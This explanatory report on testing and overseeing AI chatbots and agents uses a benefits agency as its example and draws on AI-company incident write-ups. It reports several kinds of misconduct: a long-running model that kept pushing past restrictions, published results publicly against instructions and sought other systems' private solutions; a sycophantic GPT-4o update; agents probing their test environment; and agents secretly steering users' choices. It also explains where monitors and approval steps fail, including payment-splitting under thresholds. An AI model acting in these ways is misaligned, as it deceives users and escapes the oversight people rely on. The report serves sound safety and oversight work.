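The claimant who asks whether she can still claim while "working a bit" could get dozens of acceptable replies. The chatbot can also state the earnings limit correctly and still fail her by not asking whether she is self-employed or by agreeing with a mistaken plan.

Testers can score each reply on several questions, such as whether it states the rule correctly, whether it leaves out anything important, and whether the chatbot passed the user to a person when it should have. They need to set the pass mark carefully, because if a chatbot passes each of five checks 96% of the time and its failures are unrelated, only about 82% of its replies pass all five.

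Such checks find only the faults someone thought to look for. OpenAI learnt this in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT.

### The over-agreeable GPT-4o update

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company's checks before release had given mixed signals:

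| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including maths, coding and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. A larger trial probably wouldn't have helped. It would have measured more precisely how much people liked the replies, but the fault was that the model told people what they liked to hear. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new training signal, and its user trials rely partly on the same ratings. The change that caused the problem could therefore also improve the model's trial results.

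OpenAI believes that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the fault. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

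The company then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when metrics look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and planned a trial phase for volunteers before some releases.

Giving testers' unease more weight is sensible, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If that happens with most updates, blocking a release whenever any tester is uneasy would stop most releases. The benefits agency could instead delay a release whenever two testers independently report the same unease, and write a test for the suspected fault.

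### Three faults in Claude

A chatbot can also get worse when nobody has changed the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the servers and software that run its Claude models:

- From 5 August 2025, Anthropic's system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change to how the company spread its traffic made it worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August.
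- From 25 August, a wrong setting sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious mistakes into computer code.
- New code for choosing each word, released in late August, exposed a hidden fault in another program. The software could then drop the most probable word from consideration.

Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measures, spot checks by engineers and an early release to a small group. Its evaluations didn't detect a decline in Claude's quality, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake.

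Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual mix of feedback and opened an investigation only in late August. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Because the system tended to keep sending a user to the same wrong server, some people had repeated trouble while others had none.

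The early fault was small enough for a well-designed test to miss. Suppose that 4% of replies are normally bad, and that the fault replaces a good reply with a bad one in half of the requests it affects. If it affects 0.8% of requests, the rate of bad replies rises from 4% to 4.4%. Detecting that takes about 39,000 replies in each group, by the earlier formula for two separate groups. If it affects 16% of requests, the rate rises to 12%, and fewer than 200 replies in each group would be enough. Anthropic could therefore have caught the fault at its worst if it had been running even a small test on the live service at the time.

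Anthropic has since built more sensitive evaluations and a check for unexpected characters. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the live service and to build better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy. Both companies' accounts are unusually frank, but each company investigated itself, and neither company reported how many people received harmful or wrong advice.

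### When the supplier changes the product

An agency that rents its chatbot has less control than either of these companies. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. It didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it admits that its release notes contained too little information. A customer who waits for a notice before testing can miss an update.

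Some suppliers let business customers stay on a fixed version of a model. This would protect the agency from a new version's personality, but not from faults like Anthropic's, which affected versions already in use. Two agencies using the same model could also have been affected differently by those faults, depending on which cloud service they used. On Amazon's Bedrock, the share of Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers peaked at 0.18%, while on Google's Vertex AI it was below 0.0004%.

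The agency could put the same 300 questions to its live chatbot every day, through the same connection that claimants use, and chart the failures. If 4% of answers normally fail, it would expect 12 failures a day. It could investigate whenever it finds 23 or more, the first whole number more than three standard deviations above 12. A rise in the failure rate to 12% would almost certainly trigger an investigation on the first day, but a rise to 4.4% would add only about one failure a day, which nobody would notice. Users' complaints can still help reveal these smaller faults, especially if the chatbot's screen lets people report a bad reply in one click.

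Sidhu and colleagues note that no single organisation sees all the signs of an incident. A supplier can compare thousands of customers, while the agency knows which claimants later lost money. A contract could require each to warn the other, and the supplier to give notice of changes and keep the previous version available. The agency also shouldn't treat a supplier's statement that an incident is over as proof. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), its public notice about the faults, marked the incident resolved on 17 September, but according to the postmortem, Bedrock would have the routing fix by 18 September.

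### Long chains of actions

Suppose the agency gives an agent the warehouse worker's claim. The agent might read the form, fetch his tax records, notice the duplicate pay record, email his old employer, correct the file, issue the payment and write to the worker. If each of 20 steps goes right 99% of the time and the agent never corrects a mistake, it completes 82% of claims without an error. With 100 steps, it completes 37% without an error. Real agents can correct some mistakes, but in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that early errors in long tasks compound over every later step.

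Some errors also have lasting effects. A caseworker can delete a wrong note from the file, but she can't take back an email that told the employer about the claim. Testers therefore have to check the steps the agent took as well as whether the man got the right payment. The full record of these steps is called a trajectory.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The company first allowed only limited, monitored use by its own staff, which revealed behaviour that earlier tests had not. When the model met a restriction, it kept trying, whereas earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. In one case it published results on a public website, although its user had told it to share them only within the company. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to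 a problem.

OpenAI paused internal use, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reads the whole series of steps, because together they can have an unacceptable result even if each one looks harmless. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

OpenAI tested these safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged every miss low severity. It then restored limited access, and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious attempt to bypass the safeguards.

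The pause is good evidence for starting with limited, monitored use, because OpenAI found the problem before giving the model to the public. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker. OpenAI gives no counts, and it replayed the kinds of incident that had guided the new safeguards, so the result doesn't show how the safeguards would handle a new kind. One of the misses that OpenAI rated as minor was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop. A stricter reviewer would have recorded it as a near miss, since it did no harm only because it timed out.

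### AI monitors with people behind them

No company can have people read every trajectory, so AI monitors do most of the reading. The benefits agency could arrange review in layers:

1. A fast filter checks each action before it runs and blocks anything forbidden, such as a payment to an account that belongs to nobody on the claim.
2. A slower monitor, usually another language model, reads the whole trajectory and gives it a risk score.
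3. Trajectories that score above an alert threshold go to a person. This works like a referral threshold because it selects single cases, but the person who reads one may find a fault that affects every claim.
4. That person can dismiss the alert, limit what the agent may do, or stop it.

Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar arrangement among AI suppliers. Some of these suppliers also search their logs periodically for failures that the faster checks can't detect. The first layer can act without waiting for a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model under test aggressively probes its testing environment or tries to leave it. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

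The agency should plan what happens to unfinished work when someone stops an agent. If the agent has issued a payment but not recorded it, a caseworker who takes over might pay the claimant twice.

### A million actions a day

Suppose that a large organisation's agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor catches 90 of those, and a person needs five minutes to check each alert. The workload then depends almost entirely on how often the monitor flags harmless actions:

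| Harmless actions flagged | Alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,089 | 0.9% | 112 |
| 0.1% | 1,090 | 8% | 12 |
| 0.01% | 190 | 47% | 2 |

A monitor that is right about 99% of harmless actions still produces more than 100 false alarms for every real one here, because only one action in 10,000 is harmful. This is the base-rate effect again. An organisation with three reviewers could check only 270 of the 10,089 alerts. If it picked them at random, it would find two or three of the 100 harmful actions.

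Raising the monitor's threshold would shorten the queue but would usually also let more harmful actions through. A second filter has the same drawback. If it keeps 80% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones, the 10,089 alerts fall to 572, including 72 real ones. If the reviewers recognise 60% of those, they find 43 of the original 100, so the layers together miss more than half, even though each looks reasonably good alone.

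Random audits work well for ordinary errors but hardly help with harm this rare. In every row of the table, the monitor misses ten harmful actions among roughly a million that it doesn't flag. A daily check of 100 unflagged actions would find one about every 1,000 days. To learn how much gets through, the organisation has to use seeded errors and count how many pass every layer. It also needs to check the monitor against people's judgements, as it would any automated grader.

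### How much people review at the leading AI companies

The companies that build the most advanced models also use agents heavily in their own research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, November 2026), a paper from the testing organisation Apollo Research, estimates that less than 0.01% of this agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. The estimate is based on statements by two companies.

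One estimate, inferred from OpenAI's voluntary reporting, is that monitors passed between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding trajectories to people. Anthropic reports that its monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, or about 100,000 a week, and that people review about 50 a week. The total is therefore between 50 million and 100 million transcripts a week, of which people review at most 0.0001%.

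The calculation for Anthropic covers only the company's most-used internal platform, and Pistillo and colleagues had to infer the total. The estimate also counts only dedicated safety review, so it leaves out engineers who read the code their own agents wrote. But Anthropic's figure is so far below 0.01% that the total would have to be wrong by a factor of 100 to change the conclusion for the company.

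Review can work even when people check a tiny share of actions, if the monitors choose those actions well. In the best row of the table, people check 190 of a million actions, or 0.019%, and those 190 include 90 of the 100 harmful ones. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that a second stage removes false positives before the 50 or so trajectories reach Anthropic's researchers. It also shows that coverage is uneven, with the monitors reading every output of some kinds, a quarter of the consequential actions by common coding agents, and about 0.02% of the traffic in the last category.

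Nobody outside the companies can tell how much harm the process catches. Pistillo and colleagues note that Apollo has planted failures in real trajectories to test monitors at both companies, but they found no published test of the human reviewers. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not extensively evaluate its summarising and human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues propose reporting the share of planted flaws that both monitors and reviewers miss. Apollo has an interest in this proposal because it does this kind of testing. But airport security and medical laboratories already use similar tests, and the share of activity reviewed doesn't measure how much harm is caught.

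Speed matters as much as accuracy when an agent can act hundreds of times an hour. Anthropic's reviews almost always happen within a week. In an incident OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. The slow part was acting on the alert, so the agency should let whoever receives an alert pause the agent immediately.

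Pistillo and colleagues also worry about surges of flags. If one incident produced 5,000 flags and people could review only 50 a week, the backlog would take nearly two years to clear. This is probably too pessimistic, since people normally review 50 a week but may be able to review more. They could also group similar flags, or shut the agents down first and read the flags later. However, an organisation won't know how its reviewers cope with 5,000 flags until it has tried a drill.

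### Approval before an action or review afterwards

A simpler safeguard is to have a person approve everything an agent does. At ten seconds per action, approving a million actions a day would take about 370 people, and few of them would pay attention for long. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asks permission by default before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic found that users eventually stop looking closely at what they approve.

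Many users stop approving individual steps altogether. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* describes an Anthropic study in which people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approvals about 20% of the time, while people with around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for the newer users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that they interrupted when something seemed unusual.

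Resilient Cyber sees this as a deliberate change of strategy, from approving steps to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction. A user who interrupts may still have missed the most dangerous step.

The agency can choose between approval and later review by asking how much of the harm a later reviewer could still undo. Take *p*, *c* and *L* from the referral rule, and let *u* be the share of the loss that someone can undo afterwards. If a person would review the action either way, doing it beforehand saves an extra

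*p* × *c* × (1 − *u*) × *L*

and is worthwhile if this is more than the cost of making the work wait. Suppose 1% of the agent's actions are wrong, reviewers catch 60% of them, and waiting costs £1 per action. For a £2,000 payment of which the agency could later recover a quarter, approval beforehand saves 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.75 × £2,000, or £9. For a note on a file, where a mistake costs £20 and a caseworker can undo 95% of the harm, it saves less than a penny.

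A workable policy might look like this:

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to reverse | Let the agent act and audit a sample, as with notes on a file | Let the agent act, but have a person review it the same day, as with a change to next month's payment |
| Hard to reverse | Have an AI monitor check first, as with a routine letter | Require a person's approval, as with deleting records or sending a large sum to a new bank account |

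The agency can also move actions into the top row by holding payments for a day, saving emails as drafts, or keeping deleted files for a month. Each measure gives a reviewer time to undo a mistake, but a claimant who needs money for food today shouldn't have to wait a day for review.

Approval still depends on a person forming her own view. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which each person's AI agent had been secretly assigned an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. We can't tell how much the agents swayed them without knowing how often they would have chosen it anyway. Still, an approval screen that contains only the agent's summary is a poor safeguard. For a large payment, the caseworker should see the original records and the agent's earlier steps.

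The policy also has to cover combinations of actions. An agent that needs approval for any payment above £1,000 could send 500 payments of £40, or £20,000 in all, without asking anyone. A daily limit of £5,000 on unapproved payments would stop it after 125 payments in a day.
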